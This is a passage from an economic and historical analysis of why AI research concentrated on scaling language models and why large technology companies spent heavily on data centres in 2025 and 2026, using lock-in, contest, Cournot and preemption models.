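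The survey is also limited as evidence of herding because it did not compare people's opinions with the subjects they chose to work on. Almost three-quarters of the respondents were academics, who had reason to resent a kind of research they often couldn't afford. And language models have improved so much since 2022 that the 17% may have been closer to the truth than their colleagues.

### How a successful method attracts more work

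A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare methods by score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises an argument by Koch and Peterson that comparing methods this way helped deep learning displace other methods after about 2014. Researchers can usually raise a neural network's score by adding data and compute, so those who need a record score to publish have a safe way to get one. A method may get no credit for being easier to understand or needing less data.

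But benchmarks can also expose weak ideas. Some of the 26 researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and 2023 said that benchmarks had helped the field abandon techniques that were elegant but worked badly. Others blamed benchmarks for the long neglect of neural networks, which now dominate the field but scored poorly before 2011.

The interviewees said that almost everyone in the field had come to use the same few programming tools. One said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Trained models such as BERT strengthened this tendency, because researchers could download one and adapt it instead of building their own. New students could start producing results within weeks instead of six months, but a project that didn't fit the common tools now took more effort by comparison.

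*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the papers that used closed models, whose parameters are not public. Results that researchers present as true of language models in general may therefore be true only of OpenAI's.

Success creates jobs for people who know the successful method. Lu and colleagues found that moderately well-established mid-career researchers were the most likely to move into AI. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), the share of language researchers' papers at specialist language conferences fell from about 80% in 2020 to 63% in 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%.

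Peer review can add to the pressure. One interviewee told Gururaja and colleagues that anyone who tried to break with the dominant approach would get bad reviews, which had become "fatal". Most others had milder complaints, mainly that the field had grown so fast that inexperienced people now reviewed much of its work.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. GPUs, developed for graphics, happened to be good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores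 and four GPUs.

Chip designers have since built processors specifically for neural networks, which may put other ideas at a disadvantage. Hooker describes capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so nobody was likely to make one for an unproven method.

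*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape hardware, by writing software for new kinds of chips before they are widely available. Manufacturers specialised their chips for matrix multiplication because neural networks had already proved useful. The hardware lottery explains why the dominant approach became harder to leave, but it doesn't show that a better one exists.

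### Lock-in

These mechanisms resemble a model of technological lock-in that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1989, in which a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In one of his examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next user, so everyone else also chooses A and B's value stays at 4. If users had adopted B instead, it would have been worth 13 after 30 adoptions, the same as A after 30, and 34 after 100, compared with 20 for A.

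If people have different preferences, chance can decide which technology wins. Suppose half of users prefer technology A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 point to its value. If people value their favourite 5 points more than the alternative, those who prefer B will switch to A once it has six more users than B. From then on, everyone chooses A. B could have won just as easily if its supporters had arrived first.

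Lock-in is harder to reverse than an informational cascade because the tools and skills that others have built around the popular technology really do make it better for each new user. A graduate student may be right to choose transformers even if the field would gain from more variety.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that further progress with current methods will reduce the incentive to invest in alternatives, which are riskier and take longer to pay off. It notes that the rising cost of compute increases that incentive, since a cheaper method would be worth more, but predicts that current methods will keep attracting most of the money.

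### The case that scaling simply worked

Researchers may also have converged on scaling because it worked better. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the classic case for this view in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and simpler methods that could use more computation overtook those programs. In chess and Go, the simpler methods searched through possible moves, and in Go they also learned from self-play. In speech and vision, they learned from data. Michael and colleagues quote Sutton's conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

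On this reading, a narrower field is a sign that researchers have learned. Once several decades of evidence favour one kind of method, continuing to divide effort equally among all of them would be wasteful. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient for developing an existing approach, but object that the next breakthrough may have to combine ideas that nobody is working on. The history of neural networks supports this objection, because a small group continued to work on them for decades while most of the field pursued something else.

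Sutton's history is compatible with a hardware lottery. The methods that succeeded in it were those that could use the computers that had become cheap, and a different kind of cheap computer might have favoured different methods. His argument also doesn't favour language models in particular. In a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he criticised them for learning to imitate human text instead of learning from experience, and expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

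### Telling lock-in from a better method

Large language models would lead today whether researchers had imitated successful scaling or converged on a better method, so their lead doesn't show which happened. A fairer test would give an alternative comparable compute, engineering and time. If the alternative still did worse, that would support convergence on a better method. Few alternatives have had such a test, since it might cost as much as training a leading model.

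A cheaper test would compare how quickly methods improve with scale. Suppose a new method makes twice as many errors as the standard one at today's scale, but its error falls as *C*^−0.10, where *C* is compute, while the standard method's error falls as *C*^−0.05. The new method would catch up when

2 × *C*^−0.10 = *C*^−0.05,

with *C* measured as a multiple of today's compute. The solution is 2^20, or about a million times as much. Even if compute for both methods grew 4.5-fold a year, catching up would take about nine years. A company that looked only at current results would reject the better method, as Arthur's first users do. But small experiments could reveal the steeper curve, so the repeated failure to find one would be evidence against lock-in.

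Researchers also changed methods faster than they would have in a field that was firmly locked in. Deep learning displaced well-established techniques within a few years of AlexNet. At the conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied, the number of papers on diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing random noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Laboratories quickly adopted DeepMind's correction to the scaling laws and OpenAI's reasoning models.

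However, all of these methods ran well on GPUs. Their adoption shows that researchers will readily switch to a better method if it suits the equipment they already have, but it is little evidence of how they would treat methods like capsule networks that would need different chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that diffusion models for text could lose out to transformers because companies have optimised their hardware for transformers. The evidence for lock-in is therefore stronger for hardware than for the choice of algorithm.

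### Investors back the dissenters

Some of the best-known critics of the dominant approach have raised large sums. Ilya Sutskever, a leading promoter of scaling at OpenAI, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company, which had no product, raised $1 billion that September and, according to press reports, another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. In November 2025 Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and led everyone to do the same thing. He thought AI had returned to an age of research, though with big computers.

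Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company, which became AMI Labs. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun wants to build world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop without predicting every detail. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which focuses on learning from experience. In February 2026, journalists reported it was seeking about $1 billion.

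*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) repeats LeCun's argument that errors build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of taking an answer off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens would stay on course only 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), and one of 10,000 tokens would almost never stay on course. But reasoning models often do better when they write more, because they can correct earlier mistakes. The errors are evidently not independent, which weakens the argument considerably.

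The funding is evidence that imitation of scaling was not universal. Investors, including companies that profited from scaling, funded other approaches while language models were improving quickly. Alphabet and Nvidia, for example, both reportedly invested in Safe Superintelligence. A small stake in an alternative is sensible insurance for a company that depends on the current approach.

The three companies had together raised or sought only about $5 billion, less than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend on capital investment in 2026. The money also went to people already famous for earlier work. An unknown researcher with an equally good idea would have found it much harder to raise $1 billion. Safe Superintelligence had published almost nothing about its methods, so most outsiders could judge its founders' records better than its ideas. Investors who follow a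 celebrated researcher, or other investors, are also relying on someone else's judgement.

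## 2025 to 2026: record spending, rivalry and customer demand

Investors gave a few billion dollars to critics of scaling while the largest technology companies spent hundreds of billions on data centres. The table shows those companies' capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from the companies' own results, and the 2026 figures come from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Fitzgerald and Chittum, 2026).

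| Company | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 91 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 72 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| **These four** | **413** | **210** | **720–740** |

These totals are somewhat higher than they would be on the cash basis used for 2020 to 2024, because Microsoft and Meta also count some leases. Meta (2026), for example, includes repayments on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. At the middle of the range, the four companies would spend 77% more in 2026 than in 2025.

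By the end of October, the companies had given no figures for their 2027 spending, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thought a combined $1 trillion was likely, barring a serious slowdown. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expected spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Such forecasts have tended to be too low. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected spending to grow by about 20%, but it grew by more than 50% each time.

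Oracle is smaller but has stretched its finances further. It spent $21 billion in the year to May 2025 and later planned to spend about $50 billion in the year to May 2026. It borrowed $43 billion in that second year, as Gibson (2026) reports in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confidence*.

The four larger companies are also running short of spare cash. Their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

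Contracts already commit Alphabet to much of its future spending. At the end of September 2026 it had promised suppliers $924 billion, in addition to $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The June figure was $811 billion, about $500 billion more than a quarter earlier, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026). Alphabet's decision to spend is better dated to that quarter than to the years in which it will pay. Because of these contracts, high spending in 2027 will be weak evidence of what Alphabet's managers believe at the time.

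### Suppliers that fund their customers

The AI laboratories promised to spend far more than they earned. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to put $500 billion into American data centres over four years. OpenAI later agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. By November its commitments had passed $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026). That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion.

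Anthropic's contracts were smaller. In October 2025 it arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. In November it promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. As part of that agreement, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia, whose chips Microsoft would use, said it would invest up to $10 billion.

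This is circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a larger example, a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI for data centres full of Nvidia chips. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that most of the money would go back to Nvidia. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia, well short of that maximum. AMD, a rival chip company, offered OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as part of a deal for OpenAI to buy AMD's GPUs.

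The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such transactions made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Suppliers and lenders put up about 68 cents for every dollar of promised revenue. If a laboratory gets into trouble, its investors lose the value of their stake and the expected sales at the same time. As recently as April 2026, the IMF thought a slowdown among companies with this kind of financing would have only a modest effect on financial stability.

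Circular deals could make customer demand look larger than it is. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the company's chips, and those chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion in sales and owns $10 billion of the laboratory's shares, but has given up only $3 billion. If the chips would otherwise have stayed in a warehouse, the deal has created demand. If another customer would have paid cash for them, the chip company has given up the full $10 billion, and the deal has only changed who gets the chips.

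The market of 2025 and 2026 was closer to shortage than to surplus. Goswami reports that the newest GPUs were scarce and that less than 1% of the data-centre space for rent in Northern Virginia, the largest American market, was vacant in 2024. But many companies used less than half the capacity of the GPUs they already owned, so not every chip was in short supply. Circular financing probably did more to help OpenAI and Anthropic outbid other buyers than to create demand for chips.

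*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives these deals a much larger role, concluding that such arrangements drove up the cost of training. An ordinary investor wants a start-up to keep its computing bill low, but a cloud company that owns part of a laboratory also profits when the bill rises. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and by February 2026 valued its stake at $60.6 billion, a figure based partly on Amazon's own assumptions. But the compute used in notable models had been growing more than fourfold a year since 2010, long before cloud companies owned stakes in laboratories, so the deals can't have started that growth, though they may have helped the laboratories pay for it.

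### Zuckerberg on wasting money

In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg made an unusually direct case for matching competitors' spending. He said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that the risk of spending too little was higher, Fortune (2025) reported. He accepted that Meta might lose the money, whereas in 2024 Pichai had defended Google's spending partly on the ground that it could find other uses for spare data centres.

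In October 2026, according to Dina, he said that Meta had committed $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone could tell him it would work. When he asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure, Wang replied that it was not clear at all. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, kept warning about the cost of failure.

This fits rivalry better than an informational cascade, because a manager who took competitors' success as proof would have been more confident. But Wang may have doubted whether Meta could catch up rather than whether large models work. Zuckerberg was also speaking just after the release of Muse Wonder, which Gerut calls Meta's first frontier model, when he could easily present the gamble as courage.

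Meta kept spending even when its own results disappointed. In July 2026 Zuckerberg told staff that work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had not sped up as he had expected. Meta raised the lower end of its planned spending range that month and again in October. An analyst at the research company Forrester said Meta was "spending ahead of proven product demand" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Pivot to AI Is Blowing Up in His Face Spectacularly*).

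Zuckerberg also has a motive that involves a competitor, Apple, but not imitation. Meta's apps have had to follow Apple's rules on iPhones for years, and Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, presents the AI spending as an attempt to own the whole system this time. Meta wants its agents to shop for people, for example. A company with that aim might build its own models even if no competitor had built one first.

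Public spending pledges are poor evidence of any of these motives. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. According to Fortune, a live microphone then picked up his remark to President Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Li later said the figure covered all of Meta's planned U.S. investment, including ordinary business operations.

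Google's managers might have feared falling behind because growth in search revenue was slowing. Chittum reports that it fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and some investors blamed AI for taking Google's users. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day after the third-quarter results. Pichai had told the BBC in November 2025 that the investment boom contained "elements of irrationality" and that no company would be immune if a bubble burst. Alphabet still planned to more than double its capital expenditure in 2026. Pichai had reasons both to warn of a bubble and to keep investing, since he also noted that the internet changed the world even though companies had invested too much in its early years.

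Goswami describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by investing heavily whatever the others do, although all might be better off if they all invested less. The argument depends on his assumption that falling behind threatens a company's existence while wasted investment costs only money. That assumption is more plausible for Google than for Apple, which has stayed out of the race. It is also becoming harder to defend for companies that have to borrow to build.

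### Customers wanted more than the clouds could supply

The cloud companies faced growing customer demand as well as competition. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue more than doubled at Google Cloud and grew by 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon expected its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

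The laboratories' sales also grew faster than almost anyone had forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. Their combined figure had reached $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). A group of forecasters with strong records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

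That revenue looks small beside $730 billion of capital expenditure, but companies use what they buy for years. Alphabet reported that about 65% of its technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last from seven to 40. Suppose the other companies divide their money in the same way and their data centres last 25 years on average. The annual cost of everything the four buy in 2026 is then about

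(0.65 × $730 billion ÷ 6) + (0.35 × $730 billion ÷ 25) ≈ $89 billion,

before electricity, staff and interest. AI revenue on the scale of 2026 could cover a good part of that. The companies will add another layer of costs in 2027, however, so revenue has to keep growing quickly. In 2024 and 2025, by Goswami's figures, they had invested about $560 billion in AI infrastructure and earned only about $35 billion in revenue specific to AI.

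Use grew even faster. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied OpenRouter, a service through which customers pay to use more than 400 models. It processed 2.2 trillion tokens in January 2025, 31 trillion in January 2026 and 483 trillion in the first 27 days of September 2026. Much of the increase came from agents. A typical agent request takes about 48,000 tokens, five times as many as a request for a task other than agent work or coding. But tokens from responses that did not end with the model calling outside software also grew almost sixfold in the year to September, while the four companies' quarterly capital expenditure did not quite double.

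OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its growth may partly reflect customers who moved from other services. Tokens are also an unreliable measure of compute, because some models need far more computation per token than others. Even so, competition between suppliers alone can't easily explain growth this large, because customers paid for those tokens.

Rivalry could still have contributed to the spending, given the order of events. In January 2026, the four companies already planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, which accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase over 2025. OpenRouter's monthly traffic was then a sixteenth of what it became by September. But the companies also had reason to expect more customers, because traffic had grown about 14-fold during 2025 and many customers had signed long contracts.

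Those contracts are the main difficulty in separating demand from rivalry, because many of the customers are AI laboratories racing each other. Microsoft said in January 2026 that customers had contracted to pay it $625 billion, about 45% of it from OpenAI. For Microsoft, OpenAI's contract is customer demand, but OpenAI may have signed it partly to keep ahead of Google and Anthropic. Token use and revenue are stronger evidence of demand because they include people and businesses that wanted the models for their own work.

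### Microsoft slows down and runs short

Microsoft briefly tried to build less. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. In March, they estimated that it had abandoned more than two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe, about seven times the power demand of xAI's Colossus at the time. They attributed this largely to Microsoft's decision not to supply more computing power for OpenAI's training. Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's computing in January, when OpenAI announced Stargate.

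Microsoft's competitors did not copy its restraint. TD Cowen reported that Google took over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up abroad, and that Meta took over some in the United States. If companies followed each other's judgement about the market, the retreat by Microsoft, OpenAI's closest partner, should have made them hesitate.

Microsoft soon had too little capacity. In October 2025 Hood expected the shortage to last until at least the middle of 2026, and a year later it still had not ended. In January 2026 she estimated that Azure, which had grown by 39%, would have grown by more than 40% if Microsoft had given it all the GPUs that had come into service over the previous two quarters. Microsoft had kept some of them for its own AI products and research, so part of the shortage came from its choice to put these ahead of immediate cloud sales.

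The episode probably strengthened both explanations for later spending, because it showed that customers would use new capacity and showed rival executives what a cautious company could lose. It also counts against the idea that Microsoft was simply copying other companies, since Microsoft acted on its own forecast in early 2025 and bought more capacity when demand exceeded that forecast.

### New evidence that scale pays

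In late 2026 OpenAI and Google DeepMind published results that could set off another round of imitation. OpenAI's results concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) showed how the loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI's models had changed on samples of the company's own code that the models had not seen. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

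Standard scaling laws predict that if compute grows at a steady rate, improvement will get slower every year. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, raising training compute from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.030, and another tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.021.

Most of the acceleration must have come from better methods or better data rather than more compute. The largest training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year. To make the loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone, OpenAI would have had to grow its training runs roughly 4.5^7-fold, or 37,000-fold, a year, even without diminishing returns. OpenAI's code is a narrow test, though, and the company's models may have improved less on other kinds of text.

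The record could still encourage competitors to buy chips, because better training methods make each FLOP more productive. OpenAI also wrote that AI itself could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. A laboratory that believed this would want compute to run AI systems that do research, as well as to train models.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind connected compute to results more directly. It credited more compute and organisational investment after its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on an internal index of AI capabilities, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. At the time, the company saw no significant speed-up from using AI in its own research. But in an interview The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent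 gains. Competitors can't tell from these statements how much of Gemini's improvement they could match by buying more chips.

Rivals have not visibly responded yet. In October, Amazon and Alphabet left their spending plans for 2026 unchanged, Meta raised only the bottom of its range, and Microsoft's planned spending fell because of late deliveries. OpenAI published its record after all four had reported, and they do not normally update their plans again until late January or February. Even a large increase then would be ambiguous, because at least Amazon and Alphabet had already said they would spend more in 2027. A private memo that cited OpenAI's loss curve as a reason for a bigger budget would be much better evidence of imitation.

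### Leaders who would slow down together

Some leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that they would welcome a slower pace if others slowed too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the forum that he would prefer more time but that rivals in other countries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He later asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could discuss safety.

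A leader who says he would slow down only if others did is describing an arms race, because his speed depends on how fast he expects them to go. Customer demand alone would not produce that condition, since a company that did not fear losing ground to its rivals could slow down for safety whatever they did. But the statements concern the pace of AI development as a whole, and a laboratory could delay a more powerful model while still buying chips to serve customers. They are therefore better evidence that rivalry affects training than that it accounts for hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

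The statements may also be insincere. An executive who offers to pause if every company and country does risks little, since nobody expects them all to agree. The offer can make the executive look responsible while the company carries on as before. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that work on safety need not wait for an antitrust exemption, which casts some doubt on how much antitrust law was holding companies back.

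On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The lawsuit doesn't establish that the companies agreed to anything. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance on what companies may discuss.

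The subscribers' theory would support the case for an arms race. Companies gain from a secret agreement to slow down only if competition makes them move faster than they would jointly choose. Leaders would face that problem whether they sincerely wanted more time for safety or cynically wanted to save money. If the talk of slowing down is empty, however, it is not evidence either way.

The companies' behaviour cannot show whether they were sincere. In October, the month after the lawsuit, Alphabet repeated that its capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027. It would have done this if it was insincere, but also if it was sincere and expected its rivals to keep building.

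## Economic models of how much spending rivalry adds

Economists use contest models to estimate how much more firms spend because they have rivals. In the simplest model, *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*, such as the profit from leading the market for AI. Each firm chooses its spending once, without seeing the others' choices, and can't get the money back. Its chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

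If one firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *S*, its expected profit is

*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *S*) − *x*.

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

*V* × *S* ÷ (*x* + *S*)² = 1.

Identical firms all spend the same amount, so *S* = (*n* − 1)*x* and total spending is *nx*. Substituting these gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*².

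With four firms and a prize of $1,000 billion, each firm spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. Each has a one in four chance of winning, which is worth $250 billion on average, so its expected profit is $62.5 billion. If all four halved their spending, their odds would stay the same and each firm's expected profit would rise to about $156 billion. But if only three did, the fourth would maximize its expected profit by spending about $249 billion, which would give it a 47% chance of winning and an expected profit of about $221 billion.

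Total spending grows with the number of firms, from $500 billion with two to $900 billion with ten. A firm with no rivals would spend almost nothing, since it would win anyway.

The model overstates the waste because it assumes that spending creates no value of its own. Data centres do useful work whichever company wins the race. Suppose that every dollar spent also gives customers 40 cents' worth of benefits they don't pay for. The firms would still spend $750 billion, but society would get $300 billion in benefits from it. If the benefit were more than a dollar for each dollar spent, even $750 billion would be too little.

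The result also depends on how strongly spending affects a firm's chance of winning. If that chance depended on the square root of the firm's spending, each firm would spend half as much.

### The BIS estimate

In July 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, published a more realistic contest model in *The AI investment race*. Firms in the model compete for a few dominant positions, and their investment earns a return that depends on how productive AI turns out to be. They invest too much because each counts business taken from a rival as a gain, although the sector gains nothing from it.

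The firms in the model also hurry to commit money early to get a head start. They borrow and take stakes in one another. If revenue disappoints, they have to sell specialised hardware at the same time, which lowers its price and increases their losses. One firm's failure can spread to others through these financial links, especially if a few firms are at the centre of the network.

The paper bases its model's numbers on company accounts and disclosed deals, and estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, which it calls a conservative baseline. The ratio rises to about three if demand is less elastic, meaning that a price cut increases sales by less. A third of the investment is excess at the lower ratio and two-thirds at the higher one. Of the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend in 2026, that would be about $240 billion or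 $490 billion.

Neither sum measures how much rivalry adds to spending, because the paper compares the race with the efficient level of investment. A company without rivals might invest less than that level to keep its prices high, and rivalry would then add more than the excess over the efficient level.

The BIS also assumes the motive that supporters of the imitation hypothesis need to prove. *Progress and peril*, a chapter of its annual report, says the race "may be partly driven" by a belief that only a few companies will dominate. The model shows what that belief could cost companies if they hold it. The chapter bases its version of the calculation partly on earlier technology booms, so its results also depend on how closely AI resembles them.

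### Who counts the benefits

A standard model of competition, which goes back to the economist Augustin Cournot and is much simpler than the BIS model, helps explain why the answer depends so much on demand. Here, four firms build computing capacity at the same cost per unit and sell it at a single market price, which falls as capacity grows. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

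Each firm builds until another unit of capacity would add no more to its revenue than it costs. That happens when

price × (1 − 1 ÷ 4*e*) = cost.

If the four firms acted as a single company, they would stop building earlier, when price × (1 − 1 ÷ *e*) = cost, because they would consider that each new unit lowers the price of all the others. Society would do best if the firms built until the price equalled the cost. The table compares investment in each case.

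| Elasticity of demand | Investment compared with the best level for the four firms | Investment compared with the best level for society |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 times | 0.77 times |
| 2 | 3.1 times | 0.77 times |
| 1.33 | 4.8 times | 0.76 times |

As in the BIS paper, less elastic demand makes the over-investment look worse, but only when investment is judged by the firms' profits alone. If customers' benefits count too, the same four firms invest about a quarter too little. With an elasticity of 2, if the best total for society were $1,000 billion, a single company would spend $250 billion and the four rivals $766 billion, so rivalry would roughly triple investment and bring it closer to that total.

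The BIS paper compares investment with the technology's social returns. But *Progress and peril* describes the surplus as the sector's total payoff minus its investment costs. To the extent that this payoff leaves out what customers gain, the estimate of over-investment is too high. The Cournot model's estimate is too low because it leaves out debt, fire sales and the rush to build before anyone knows what AI will be worth.

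### A company with no rivals

In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, the investor David Cahn asks readers to imagine controlling the world's only AI company and knowing that AI will be as transformative as the internet. He thinks they would still take their time. They would wait for some revenue, find out how well liquid cooling worked, and choose the best places for new power plants and data centres. They would not commit to several years of construction at once, because the next models might need different buildings.

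Cahn concludes that the argument over capital expenditure is about how fast companies spend, not how much they eventually spend. In his account, whenever Microsoft or Amazon increases its spending, the other has a reason to match it. Scarce land, power and labour add to the pressure, because a company that waits may lose them to someone else.

A rival can change the best time to build. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and is equally likely to prove worth $18 billion or $6 billion. A company that builds now makes an average profit of $2 billion. If it waits a year to learn which value is right, it builds only in the good case, for an average profit of $4 billion, or about $3.6 billion in today's money at a discount rate of 10% a year. A company with no rivals should therefore wait. A company with a rival should build now if there is more than a 45% chance that the rival will take the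 site or the customers in the meantime.

Economists call this early move preemption. Tan applies a preemption model to the race between the United States and China to develop artificial general intelligence. He notes that the usual theory of investment under uncertainty predicts delay, but both countries have sped up.

Cahn doesn't test his thought experiment against any company's decisions. He also has an interest in the subject, since his firm backs start-ups and he says the cloud companies' heavy spending in effect subsidizes them. Google was slow to release its LaMDA chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, which gives him some support, but Google had rivals even then and may have had other reasons for the delay.

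### When a rival's success raises spending

Rivalry can raise spending without causing an arms race. In the simple contest, a firm's best response to its rivals' total spending, *S*, is

*x* = √(*V* × *S*) − *S*.

If the prize is worth $1,000 billion, a firm should spend $216 billion when its rivals together spend $100 billion, and $250 billion when they spend $250 billion. When they spend $562.5 billion, as three rivals together do in a contest among four equal firms, its best choice falls to $187.5 billion. When they spend $1,000 billion, it should spend nothing.

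A firm should therefore match an increase by its rivals only if it accounts for more than half of all spending. Each of four equal firms accounts for a quarter. If the other three together spent an extra $10 billion, the fourth should cut its own budget by about $3.3 billion, because each dollar would now improve its odds by less. The firms waste a lot of money in this contest, but they don't escalate in response to one another.

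A rival's success can still raise everyone's spending if it makes the prize look bigger. If executives had concluded from ChatGPT's success that leading the market was worth $1,200 billion instead of $1,000 billion, four firms would have raised their total spending from $750 billion to $900 billion. They would have been both learning from a rival and competing with it.

A success also affects spending by widening or narrowing the gap between rivals. Suppose two firms compete for the $1,000 billion prize and one gets more from each dollar because its methods are better. When the two are equally productive, each spends $250 billion. If one is three times as productive, each spends $187.5 billion, and if it is nine times as productive, each spends $90 billion. With a gap that large, the weaker firm has little chance of winning, so the stronger firm has less need to spend. A discovery that lets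 the weaker firm catch up makes both spend more. *Information Hazards in AI Races* similarly concludes that competition weakens when rivals learn that they are far apart and intensifies when they learn that they are close.

By this reasoning, DeepSeek's success should have raised American companies' spending if it convinced them their lead was smaller than they had thought. A breakthrough by the leader that its competitors could not copy should lower spending.

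### Patent races

In the contests described so far, firms choose their spending once and cannot react to each other's progress. In the 1980s, economists began to study patent races in which each firm can see how far its rival has got, a development that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Fudenberg helped develop these models.

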